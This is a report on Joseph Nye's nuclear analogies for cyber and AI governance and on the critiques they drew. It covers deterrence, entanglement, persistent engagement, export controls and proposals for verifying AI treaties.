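# Joseph Nye's Nuclear Analogies for Cyber and AI Governance: Critiques and Influence

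## What Nye took from nuclear history, and the limits he stated

Joseph S. Nye Jr. (1937–2025) was an American political scientist who spent most of six decades at Harvard and held national security posts under Presidents Carter and Clinton. With Robert Keohane he developed the theory of neoliberalism in international relations, which explains how states that depend on one another can cooperate while they compete. He also coined the term "soft power" for a country's ability to influence others without coercion. In its *In Memoriam*, the Weatherhead Center ranks this as perhaps his most enduring idea. His work on nuclear weapons is less famous and was more practical. In 2011 he drew on the history of nuclear arms control for guidance on cyber conflict, and in 2024 he applied the same history to artificial intelligence.

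Nye told the Carnegie Council (2011) that he came to the nuclear trade through a study of United Nations bodies in Geneva, and that the trade led him to proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. From 1977 to 1979 he was deputy to an undersecretary of state and chaired the National Security Council's group on proliferation. Much of the job concerned plutonium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. After the oil embargo of 1973, many governments expected uranium to run short and planned to extract plutonium from spent fuel. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for doing so. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Nye said that he showed a French official evidence in Paris in July 1977 that Pakistan wanted a bomb. The official answered that if this was true, France would have to change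 its position. Nye attributed the change to the information, not to American pressure. This is one participant's account of his own diplomacy, but it is a small example of what he later looked for in the whole nuclear record, which was governments seeing their own interests differently after learning something.

### The nuclear record and two claims about it

The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as a ploy to preserve the American monopoly. The first significant arms control agreement was the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states and required all other members to forgo nuclear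 weapons. Those members also had to place all nuclear material in peaceful use under the control of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Moody, 1997, *Safeguarding Nuclear Expertise*). The agency's inspectors visit civilian plants to confirm that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Checking whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it is called verification.

India, which had not signed the treaty, set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 with the help of materials from foreign civilian programmes. Countries that sold nuclear equipment then began meeting in London to agree on what they would not sell, or would sell only on conditions. Nye led the American delegation twice in 1977. That September, fifteen countries agreed on common guidelines, which they published through the IAEA in 1978.

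Nye drew two claims from nuclear history. The first, which this report calls the learning claim, is that nuclear history shows how governments slowly come to understand and manage a new technology. The second, the precedent claim, is that nuclear treaties and agencies suggest ways to control another technology. A reader can accept either claim without the other. For example, governments may well need decades and several scares to understand AI, even if nothing like the IAEA could ever inspect it. Nye makes the learning claim throughout his writing from 1987 onwards, but he states the precedent claim openly only in 2024, in one paragraph of a newspaper column.

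### How governments learn

In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, Nye (2011) says that learning occurs between states when "new knowledge gradually redefines the content of national interests" and so leads to new policies. He credits Lloyd Etheredge's book *Can Governments Learn?* (1985) with pioneering the question. Nye himself applied it to nuclear weapons during the Cold War, in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987). There he objected to the habit of explaining superpower relations by power alone. He found no overall regime, or accepted body of rules, governing the superpowers' security relationship, but he did find partial regimes on some issues within it. He also found different degrees of learning in five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problems of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the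 structure of the forces needed for deterrence.

The 1987 paper also distinguishes simple from complex learning. In simple learning, a government changes its means "without altering deeper goals" (quoted in Bar-Siman-Tov, *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution*). In complex learning, it changes its goals as well. The 2011 definition seems to describe complex learning, but later in the same article Nye allows that states also redefine their interests by adjusting to changes in their situation. This makes the concept much broader, since a government that merely yields to a stronger rival could then count as having learned.

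Nye's point is easiest to see in the case of destructive power, where Soviet and American beliefs converged before the two sides cooperated. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev recalled that when he first learned the facts about nuclear weapons, he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that neither side could ever use them. American leaders came to much the same view on their own, from weapons tests and modelling. By the time Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, both governments had acted on that belief for decades.

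### The lessons of 2011

Nye's article has ten lessons in all, and five of them matter most for the later debate about AI.

Nye expects technical change to upset early strategy. At first, planners assumed that atomic bombs would stay scarce and that only cities were worth targeting with them. Bernard Brodie and others concluded in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that having more bombs would not bring strategic superiority, that deterring war was the only rational policy, and that a country's main task was to ensure enough of its arsenal survived to strike back. The hydrogen bomb upset this thinking in the early 1950s. Nye sees miniaturisation as its main effect, because designers could now fit enormous power into the nose cone of a missile, and missiles cut warning times to less than an hour. Both sides began to fear for the survival of their arsenals, built many more weapons and drew up elaborate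 plans for fighting a nuclear war. In Nye's account, the World Wide Web similarly upset early cyber security strategies, which had concentrated on better code and on isolating the most sensitive systems. It made whole economies depend on networks that an attacker could also reach through suppliers, insiders and social media.

By Nye's own account, however, Brodie's view held up rather well. France and China still base their nuclear strategies on it, and in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 a few Soviet bombs were enough to deter an American government that had far more. The hydrogen bomb led to thirty years of abstract calculation that obscured this first strategy but did little to refute it. The case is therefore at least as much a warning against overreacting to new technology as against clinging to old plans.

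Civilian uses of a technology complicate its control. Under President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the United States offered to help other countries develop nuclear energy, partly so that public hostility to everything nuclear would not weaken deterrence. This created a powerful lobby, at home and abroad, for nuclear exports. Nye traces to this lobby the French sale to Pakistan, a German sale of enrichment technology to Brazil and some of the material for India's explosion. The two American bodies responsible for civilian control, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress, came to serve the industry they oversaw, a problem known as regulatory capture. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview, Nye recalled that when the Carter administration tried to slow the move to plutonium, a man from a large nuclear company told him he would do his best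 to get him fired. Nye thought the problem worse in cyberspace, where private firms own most of the infrastructure and have a financial reason to keep quiet about break-ins. He warned that if Congress and the White House set up new bodies for cyber security, they should expect industry to try to capture those too.

Nye argues that large organisations learn in a "lumpy and discontinuous" way, often through crises. The Berlin and Cuban crises of the early 1960s did more to change minds than years of analysis had, and shortly after the Cuban crisis President Kennedy gave the speech that prepared the way for the test ban talks. Nye thinks learning can also happen without a crisis. Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time can learn through repeated experience that restraint benefits them, and informal meetings of scientists, such as the Pugwash Conferences, also helped. In 2011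 he saw no comparable cyber crisis, only hints of one in the attacks on Estonian and Georgian networks and in Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

Nye also carried over a finding from 1987 that states reach agreement on some issues sooner than on others. The superpowers adopted some basic rules of prudence early and without a treaty: no direct fighting, no use of nuclear weapons, and open communication in a crisis. They began cooperating against proliferation in the mid-1960s but did not reach agreements about the arms race itself until the 1970s. Nye infers that states have no reason to put off smaller agreements on cyberspace just because there is no prospect of a grand bargain. He suggests breaking up the word "attack" into specific actions that states could take up separately. They would start with technical standards and crime, and address espionage and preparations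 for war much later.

Nye comes closest to treating nuclear history as a precedent in his advice on where to begin arms control. Comprehensive schemes like the Baruch Plan failed. The test ban succeeded first, because other countries could easily detect a test in the atmosphere and because the ban could be presented as an environmental measure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came next, and the superpowers aimed it at third parties rather than each other. Both superpowers gained from both agreements. Nye therefore recommends starting with criminals and terrorists in cyberspace. States might accept responsibility for attacks that cross their territory and a duty to help with forensics and repair.

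The parallel is loose because criminals can't sign a treaty, as the governments that were third parties in 1968 could. Those governments also had their own reasons to sign. In the 1987 interview Nye pointed out that many joined because they wanted inspectors in their neighbours' plants. Some of the criminals are not really third parties either, since by Nye's own account Russia and China had encouraged "patriotic hackers" while denying any part in their work. He answers that attitudes may change as states suffer the harm themselves. In 2011 he had a little evidence for this hope, citing reports that Russian criminals had begun to attack Russian targets.

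Another of Nye's lessons was that deterrence had always involved more than retaliation. He held that in cyberspace it could also rest on entanglement, the interdependence that makes an attacker suffer from the harm it does to its target. He developed this argument more fully in a 2016/17 article on cyber deterrence.

### The differences he listed himself

Before drawing any lessons, Nye asks whether nuclear history can teach anything about cyber security. He grants that at first glance it cannot, and he describes large differences between the two fields.

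A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an intruder can plant destructive code in a power grid and leave it there unnoticed for a long time, and investigators may struggle to trace it even after it has run. The potential harm also differs greatly in scale. Nye borrows a comparison from the RAND analyst Martin Libicki: losing computer networks could return a country to the economy of the 1990s, while a major nuclear war could return it to the Stone Age. Nye writes that cyber weapons pose no existential threat. An attacker can also inflict cyber damage in small doses over months, whereas any use of a nuclear weapon, however small, crosses a dramatic threshold. He adds that biological and chemical weapons might be a better comparison in these respects.

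Nuclear and cyber technology also differ in who holds them. Nuclear technology began in war and later moved into civilian life, while the Web developed in the civilian sector. Even the American military sent 90 per cent of its telephone and internet traffic over civilian networks. Terrorists face steep barriers to getting nuclear material, but anyone can cheaply rent a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In his conclusion, Nye calls the power of such non-state actors the bad news.

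For more than a decade, Russia had sought a treaty that would ban, among other things, code planted in peacetime for use in war. Nye thought cyber arms control was impossible to verify, and feared that law-abiding countries would keep such a treaty while others cheated.

Most of these differences count against the precedent claim. If nobody can verify a treaty, the NPT and its inspectors are a poor model, and Nye does not offer them as one in 2011; he takes from the NPT only the order in which agreements came. The differences weaken the learning claim less, because it is about governments rather than devices. The learners in the nuclear case were chiefly two governments that met repeatedly over forty years and could destroy each other. Nye's mechanism needs players who expect to deal with each other for a long time, and a criminal group that may dissolve next month has no such expectation.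 He expects states to do the learning, with major governments gradually discovering that they need one another against the other players. Such cooperation took until nearly the third decade of the nuclear era, and he ends by asking whether the Web, then two decades old, was approaching the same point.

### The 2024 column on AI

Thirteen years later Nye wrote a short Project Syndicate column that newspapers ran under various titles, including *Artificial intelligence and national security* (2024) in the Oman Observer. A July meeting of the Aspen Strategy Group, a circle of former officials, academics, business people and journalists that he co-chaired, prompted the column. More than fifty members and guests had spent four days discussing AI and national security. The group's *ASG Summer Workshop 2024* (2024) introduced AI as the most complex challenge to world order since the advent of nuclear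 weapons.

The Oman Observer column opens with Robert Oppenheimer and the other physicists who feared that their bomb might destroy humanity. Near the end, Nye returns to nuclear weapons and cites the NPT of 1968, which had grown to 191 members by the time he wrote. He also cites the IAEA inspectors who regularly check that countries use their civilian energy programmes only for peaceful purposes. In 1978, he adds, the leading nuclear countries agreed to restrain their exports of the most sensitive facilities and knowledge despite the Cold War. "Such a precedent suggests some paths for AI," he writes, "though there are obvious differences between the two technologies."

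Nye says no more than this about nuclear precedents for AI. In a short column, he does not specify which paths he means or what the differences are. His 2011 list would supply several differences, since AI too is mainly a commercial technology and cheap access for non-state actors is a danger he stresses elsewhere in the column. He warns that AI lowers costs and barriers for "misfits, terrorists, and other bad actors", and quotes a RAND estimate that someone could resurrect a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine can cost more than $1 billion to develop. Supplier restraint and inspections worked on a small number of large plants, but it is less obvious how they would work on a person with a laboratory and a capable model.

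Nye had helped negotiate the supplier guidelines, and he had been more guarded about them in a 1987 interview. He said the French would never have agreed to demand inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities, so the group settled for less. After the French plant fell through, Pakistan turned to enriching uranium, using stolen designs and equipment that it said was for textile mills. Export controls slowed the project, but he said this was "not a leak-proof system". He also held that non-proliferation policy has to deny countries the means to build a bomb and reassure them so that they do not want one. South Korea and Taiwan held back partly because they relied on American protection. The column mentions treaty, inspection and export restraint but leaves out reassurance, so it gives a less complete picture of non-proliferation policy than the one Nye had practised.

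Nye was also not hopeful about agreements in the near term. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI, but he reports "little optimism in Aspen about the prospects for AI arms control" and recalls that more than a decade of diplomacy at the United Nations had produced no ban on lethal autonomous weapons. His report of the mood is hard to check because the sessions were strictly off the record, according to another participant, the political scientist Graham Allison (2024), in *The National Insecurity of AI*. Nye mainly concluded that governments need to move faster. This is a little at odds with the learning claim, whose evidence is that governments took some twenty years to reach their first agreements and that nobody found a way to hurry them.

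One item on Nye's 2011 list, that the technology posed no existential threat, is less certain for AI than it was for cyber weapons. In the column, he reports that some experts fear machines far more intelligent than people will end up in charge of them, with estimates of when such machines will arrive ranging from a few years to a few decades. He does not endorse this fear and turns immediately to the risks of AI already in use. But if those experts are right, AI is closer to nuclear weapons in its destructive potential than cyber weapons ever were, though it still resembles the Web in its commercial origins and low barriers to entry.

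## The dispute over cyber conflict

Nye's 2011 article listed large differences between nuclear and cyber technology but still drew lessons from the comparison. Over the following decade, other scholars asked how much of nuclear strategy applied to cyber conflict, given those differences. Nye himself rejected part of the comparison, and by 2017 he was warning that people were misled when they applied deterrence, the best-known nuclear idea, to computer networks. He still held that governments would learn about cyber conflict much as they had learned about nuclear weapons.

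### Four nuclear ideas put to the test

Steven Miller's *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?* (2017) is a chapter in a book of historical analogies for cyber conflict. Miller cites Nye's 2011 article as further reading on his theme and does not argue against it. He begins with the contrast Nye had drawn between nuclear technology's military origins and the Web's civilian ones, and adds that for years civilian nuclear projects had to compete with the weapons programme for material and experts. Miller then asks whether each of the four main ideas by which governments learned to live with nuclear weapons would work for cyber threats.

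Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening severe retaliation. Miller points out that American planners had one coherent adversary in mind. They could have identified its attack at once, and its cities were as exposed as their own. A cyberattack can come from almost any state, gang or individual, and the victim may not know which. North Korea depends so little on networks that a threat to disrupt them would hardly frighten it. The damage from a cyberattack is also unpredictable and often temporary, so it is unclear what would count as an unacceptable threat. Miller concludes that cyber deterrence will be a partial solution at best, though he mentions Nye's idea of entanglement as one form that may work.

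Damage limitation means trying to suffer less if war comes, either by destroying the enemy's weapons first or by defending against them. Striking first makes little sense against an attacker who can use other people's computers and gives no visible sign of preparing. Defence is more promising, since operators can isolate critical systems, build in redundancy and plan for quick recovery. But weaknesses are endemic to the technology, and Miller suspects people will have to live with some vulnerability, as they do with nuclear weapons.

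Miller doubts that the big Cold War arms control treaties are a good model for cyber conflict. They limited things that each side could observe from a distance and count. Nobody can do that with cyber weapons, and a treaty among states would leave out the companies, gangs and individuals who also matter. He does support crisis communication and confidence-building measures, such as sharing information and consulting regularly, because a sudden attack of uncertain origin could easily lead a government to retaliate against the wrong party. Washington has already used a nuclear hotline in a cyber dispute. According to press reports that Nye cites, eight days before the 2016 American election it used the line between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to warn Moscow about Russian hacking. The hacking seemed to slow, though critics said that the Russians had already got most of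 what they wanted.

Miller calls cyber non-proliferation "a nonstarter". A nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and few suppliers can make either, so governments can use these choke points to control the spread of weapons. Cyber technology has many suppliers and no choke points (AI may differ here because it depends on specialised chips). Cyber technology had also spread to billions of devices already, and Miller finds it hard to imagine inspections like the IAEA's that could rule out hostile use.

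These judgments mostly weaken the precedent claim, and Nye had already conceded the most important one in 2011, when he judged cyber arms control impossible to verify. Miller is much closer to Nye on learning. He notes that some classics of nuclear strategy did not appear until fifteen or twenty years after Hiroshima, so he expects cyber deterrence to take years of similar work.

### Nye's four mechanisms

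In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016/17), Nye calls the analogy to nuclear deterrence "misleading". The United States has aimed to prevent every nuclear attack, whereas most hostile acts in cyberspace are more like crime, which governments consider worth deterring even though they can do so only imperfectly. He defines deterrence broadly, as dissuading people from an action by making them believe it will harm them more than it benefits them. He describes four ways to do this. Punishment threatens retaliation, which need not be by cyber means. Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed or less rewarding if it does. Entanglement means that an attack would also harm the attacker. Norms deter attacks because violating them would damage the attacker's reputation. Nye admits that purists would call only the first one or two of these deterrence, but he regards this as mainly a semantic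 question.

Nye illustrates entanglement with the example of a Chinese attack on the American power grid, and his other mechanisms apply to it too. The United States could punish China with anything from sanctions to military force, and an attack that killed people or destroyed property could count as an armed attack under the laws of war. Washington would need good evidence of who was responsible, but Beijing could never be sure how well it had hidden its involvement. Denial would be less effective, because a major power's intelligence service can get through most defences given enough time. Spare generators and transformers would at least limit the attack's effect. Entanglement would work even if nobody identified the attacker or retaliated, because damage to the American economy would hurt China's, and the Communist Party's legitimacy depends heavily on growth. China would also damage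 its standing by breaking a norm against attacking civilian infrastructure in peacetime, but only if other countries could tell that it was responsible.

If a criminal gang attacked the same grid for ransom, deterrence would depend more on denial. Better defences would make the attack slower and more expensive, and might send the gang looking for an easier target. The police could threaten prison, but they would first have to identify the gang and find a government willing to hand it over. Nye thinks a few dramatic convictions can deter others, such as the conviction of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road black market. Entanglement would be weak or absent. Nye compares some non-state actors to parasites that suffer if they kill their host, but others may be indifferent. Norms would mainly affect governments, by obliging them to help with forensics and prosecution.

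Nye concludes that it may be easier to deter major states from devastating attacks than to deter lesser actors from less harmful ones. A state can make the two cases harder to tell apart by using a gang as a proxy. This would delay punishment and protect the state's reputation, but the attack would still damage its own economy.

In *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Uribe, Apolis and colleagues (2019) called Nye's article "seminal", organised their account of deterrence around his four mechanisms and reproduced his summary table. They compared entanglement to sharing a rowboat with an enemy, who would be foolish to drill a hole under your seat. They also found a difficulty that Nye had not stressed, which is that entanglement is hard to see and signal, and an attacker may discover it only after suffering the consequences.

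Brandon Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, was less convinced by denial. He argued that networks have too many points of entry, many of which belong to outside contractors or depend on somebody making a mistake. Nye himself had provided some evidence for this when he reported a senior officer's remark that almost every serious intrusion into American military networks involved human error. Valeriano thought the article's critical contribution was its discussion of norms. He saw hope for a stable future if the United States and China could agree to limit what they target.

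Stefan Soesanto, a cyber defence researcher in Zürich, was a harsher critic. His *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (2022) named Nye as the most prominent advocate of entanglement and argued that no example supported it in cyberspace. Allies spy on one another. North Korean hackers apparently targeted security researchers in China, the country on which their regime depends. In 2017 an attacker planted Triton, malicious software that disables industrial safety systems, in a Saudi refinery. A security firm traced support for the operation to a Russian state institute, although Moscow valued its relations with Saudi Arabia.

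Most of these examples concern spying, which Nye did not expect entanglement to stop. In his table, entanglement restrains major uses of force and other serious attacks. Triton is better evidence for Soesanto, because its makers designed it to cause physical accidents. Soesanto is also right that Nye lacked a cyber example. The one real decision Nye cites is financial. In 2009 the Chinese army wanted to punish the United States by selling dollars, and the central bank objected that this would be costly for China. Nye's theory could explain why China has not attacked the grid, but China may also have had no reason to attack, or may have feared ordinary retaliation. Nye acknowledges that it is difficult to credit deterrence with any particular result.

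### Harknett's objection

Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, thought the search for cyber deterrence was a mistake. He responded to Nye's article in *International Security*, the journal that had published it, and their correspondence appeared as *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (2017). In an interview with Fifth Domain (2017), he argued against deterrence without mentioning Nye.

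Harknett argues that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, so it can't succeed in cyberspace, where everyone is connected to everyone else all the time and somebody is always probing for an advantage. Defenders can stop a particular attack, but this does little to reduce their opponents' capacity to try again, and every software change alters the environment in which both sides operate. Harknett calls this environment "offense-persistent". He and Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed that the United States instead compete continuously for the initiative, by finding its own weak points before others exploit them and by exploiting those of its adversaries.

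Harknett denied that this would lead to constant war. He argued that American restraint had been more dangerous, because it had encouraged other countries to become steadily more aggressive. He also doubted that governments could set norms in advance, since shared expectations about behaviour develop from how governments act.

Harknett opposed using nuclear deterrence as a model, but like Nye he drew on nuclear history. He admired Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling for seeing that nuclear weapons required new concepts, and he wanted strategists to develop new concepts for cyberspace. This is close to the first lesson Nye drew in 2011, that technical change upsets early strategy, but Harknett disagreed with him about which strategy was now out of date. In his October 2017 talk *Cyber Persistence*, Harknett said that much academic research had also stayed locked in a deterrence paradigm.

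US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, largely adopted Harknett's approach in 2018. Under the name "persistent engagement", it began disrupting adversaries' operations at the source, and American officials credited it with stopping Russian interference in that year's congressional elections. Nye answered the doctrine's supporters in a 2019 column in the Taipei Times. He called persistent engagement "a useful addition to the arsenal" but accused them of setting up "a false dichotomy" between it and deterrence. He argued that disrupting attacks raises an adversary's costs, which is part of deterrence. He thought the doctrine could help especially with countries like North Korea, which have too few economic ties for entanglement to restrain them. But he worried that entering other countries' networks might lead to escalation, and he wanted explicit communication where the doctrine's supporters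 relied on tacit bargaining.

Harknett and Nye disagree largely because they judge deterrence by different standards. Harknett applies the nuclear standard, under which one attack is a failure. Nye had abandoned that standard for cyberspace and would count fewer or milder attacks as a success. His version is more realistic but harder to disprove, since almost any restraint by an adversary could be taken as evidence for it. Uribe and colleagues sensibly suggested setting different goals according to the severity of the attack. Governments would try to deter all of the gravest attacks, where the few capable attackers are easier to identify. They would expect to deter only some of the lesser ones, and persistent engagement might help with those.

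American policy drew on both sides. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, set up to devise a national cyber strategy, recommended "layered cyber deterrence", which included persistent engagement. Soesanto found it odd to build a deterrence strategy on a doctrine whose inventors had said that deterrence was not credible. He also found no clear public evidence that Cyber Command's operations had deterred anyone. The Russian troll farm and the criminal network that Cyber Command disrupted both recovered. The doctrine's inventors still had not accepted deterrence either. In 2023, Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett complained to a military journal, in *Letter to the Editor*, that two pieces in the same issue, one of them an article on deterrence, had described their theory in conflicting ways.

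### The Web's third decade

Nye ended his 2011 article by asking whether the Web was nearing the age that nuclear technology had reached when cooperation on it began. That question can be tested against the decade from about 2011 to about 2021.

The dispute began fairly well for Nye. In July 2015 a United Nations group of governmental experts, which included all the states with significant cyber capabilities, issued a report on restraining attacks on certain civilian targets, and the leaders of the G20 endorsed it. Nye thought that limiting targets was more practical than banning weapons, because a harmful program may differ from a harmless one by a single line of code, and because a country that destroyed its stockpile could quickly make another. He drew partly on the history of nuclear weapons. In the 1950s the American army treated small nuclear weapons as normal equipment, and in 1954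 and 1955 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told President Eisenhower that defending positions in Asia would require them. Eisenhower declined to use them, and over the following decades a taboo developed against any use of nuclear weapons. Nye judged that cyber norms were still at the first stage of a similar process, or perhaps entering the second.

The second agreement was between the United States and China. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property for economic advantage. China had until then refused to distinguish commercial espionage from other spying. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers for commercial hacking in 2014 and signaled in the summer of 2015 that sanctions might follow. *Can Chinese Technology Policy Tell Us Anything About Cyber?*, an earlier Council on Foreign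 Relations post by an admirer of Nye's 2011 article, had used his method of taking lessons from another field, but drew them from technology policy instead of nuclear history. It inferred that China might yield to pressure from presidents and from several countries at once, though progress would be "glacially slow and uneven".

Neither agreement held up well. In December 2015, five months after the UN report, malicious software cut power to some 225,000 Ukrainian electricity customers for several hours. The attack hit the kind of target the UN norm was meant to protect, but it was not a clear breach because the norm applied to peacetime and Russia and Ukraine were already in conflict. An American indictment cited by Soesanto alleges that Chinese hackers installed malware at an aircraft servicing company in New Jersey about a month after Xi's pledge on theft. Soesanto considers that agreement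 effectively dead by November 2018. Nye had claimed only, in 2016/17, that China had changed its declared policy and "perhaps" its behaviour.

In *Controlling Cyber Conflict* (2017), Nye still wrote that the nuclear age offered lessons for thinking about norms. By 2022, he was writing that relentless bad news gave the impression of "an ungoverned online world that is growing more dangerous by the day" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2022).

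Nye was partly right about the timing, since states did start to cooperate in the Web's third decade. But they produced voluntary norms and a short-lived pledge, whereas by the third decade of the nuclear age the nuclear powers had concluded binding treaties on testing, proliferation and missile defence. The evidence of learning is also thin. Nye expected states to restrain themselves as they saw how much their own economies depended on the internet. China changed its policy in 2015 after a threat of sanctions, which looks more like yielding to pressure than a new understanding of its interests. The United States did revise its thinking after failing to deter years of attacks, but it concluded that it should fight back more often.

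## The objection that AI is diffuse, dual-use and hard to verify

Critics of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons raise much the same doubts as Miller did about cyber weapons. They argue, roughly, that nuclear controls worked because few actors had the technology, outsiders could tell military use from civilian use, and inspectors could count the material. AI lacks all three features, they say, so nuclear controls will not work for it.

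Stewart (*Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, 2023), Sepasspour (*A reality check and a way forward...*, 2023), and Klyman and Piliero (*AI and the A-bomb*, 2024) each made parts of this argument against the nuclear analogy in general. Klyman and Piliero never mention Nye, and the other two articles came out the year before his column on AI.

The objection threatens the precedent claim but has little effect on the learning claim. It also relies on assertions about nuclear history, some of which are less well supported than the assertions about AI.

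### Diffusion

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, but firms lead the development of AI. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Finished models also spread more easily than nuclear technology. A country that helps another build a bomb has to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges or scientists across borders, and intelligence agencies watch for this. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model and strip out its safeguards with a little further training. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models only a generation behind the best were free to download. Even without the weights, developers can imitate a model by training a new one on its answers, a technique called distillation.

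Defenders of the precedent claim respond that the supply of AI hardware is concentrated in a few companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, dominates the production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia, an American company, dominates chip design. Klyman and Piliero accept that compute is a finite input that governments can control, and that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of it.

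In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They think plutonium and enriched uranium meet this test but chips do not. Smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips to China on a large scale, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they already have.

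The contrast with plutonium is overdrawn. Countries with the right plants can make their own plutonium and enriched uranium, so suppliers tried to control equipment and knowledge, and Pakistan got around them with stolen designs. Nuclear export controls mostly delayed proliferation. Horowitz and Kahn think export controls on AI can cause delays too, so the two cases differ mainly in how long the delay lasts. A country without centrifuges might need many years to get them, while a developer without the best model may be able to download one that is nearly as good.

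Compute is therefore a choke point for training the most capable models, but a much weaker one for using models that already exist. Sastry and colleagues advocate controlling compute, but according to Hatz, in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), they concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

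### Civilian and military uses

Klyman and Piliero accept that nuclear technology is dual-use but see a clear distinction between its peaceful and military forms. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or plutonium extracted from spent fuel, and they hold that producing either has no peaceful purpose. They find no such distinction in AI. A system that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes marketing emails can also write disinformation.

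Nye's work in the Carter administration is evidence against the first half of this contrast, since many governments then wanted plutonium for reactors, not bombs, and American diplomats had to persuade them to give it up. Such diplomacy helped create the line that Klyman and Piliero describe. They mention that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive fuel and agree not to enrich their own. The agreements and inspectors would have been unnecessary if the line followed from the technology alone.

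Engineers have also sometimes found ways to tell permitted weapons from banned ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that could tell the two apart by the neutrons they gave off, as Fujimoto and Benz describe in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Hickey, one of the scholars Hatz reviews, draws the lesson that researchers should look for ways to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to distinguish.

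The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is harder to answer. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so governments could tolerate the burden of inspecting it. Inspecting every use of AI would mean inspecting most of the economy. Horowitz and Kahn add that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position in the world. The strategic value of AI rises by degrees, at least short of superintelligence, so negotiators would have to choose a threshold themselves.

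One response to the objection is to apply the nuclear model to only some AI. Vermeer, in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), suggests that the model may suit AI that needs substantial resources and physical assets that governments can monitor. He would govern low-risk AI more like the internet, and accessible but dangerous AI more like genetic engineering. This weakens the objection considerably for the largest training runs. It helps little with the misfits and terrorists who worried Nye in 2024, since they are the people most likely to use accessible AI.

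### What inspectors could count

The IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country could make one bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. Inspectors compare a plant's declared stock with their own measurements to check whether any material is missing. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors would find no shortfall. Inspectors also cannot examine a model as they would a missile. Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for looking inside neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive.

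In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker proposes using the chips that train AI models to verify compliance with treaties. Baker considers only treaties on training that uses thousands of specialised chips, such as a rule that developers must stop training a large model if its ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level. The chips would contain a mechanism to help with verification, such as an activity log that nobody could alter without leaving traces. Inspectors would keep accounts of the chips, much as they do of uranium, and check that nobody had moved or tampered with them. They could then use the chips' records to check how developers had trained their models.

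Baker argues that the main political obstacles to such a scheme resemble ones that nuclear negotiators overcame:

| Obstacle | What states accepted in the nuclear case | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of spying | The superpowers disclosed the locations of their missile bases. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that hid their design. | Ways to inspect chips without exposing data or software |
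| Cost | States paid for IAEA inspections and put up with the interruptions. | Affordable chip mechanisms and rules limited to large data centres |
| Lack of precedent | The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities and later looked for secret ones. | A modest first system that states can easily expand |

Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear non-proliferation. His conclusion depends on the preparations in the last column, which he calls "tall orders". He did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI, which soon afterwards proposed an agency like the IAEA for AI.

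Preparation would not remove some of the scheme's limits. It would not stop anyone from copying a model after training. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to weapons grade release distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, but Baker knew of nothing comparable for AI. He also thought states would probably be less willing to accept the burdens of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was still a relatively low priority.

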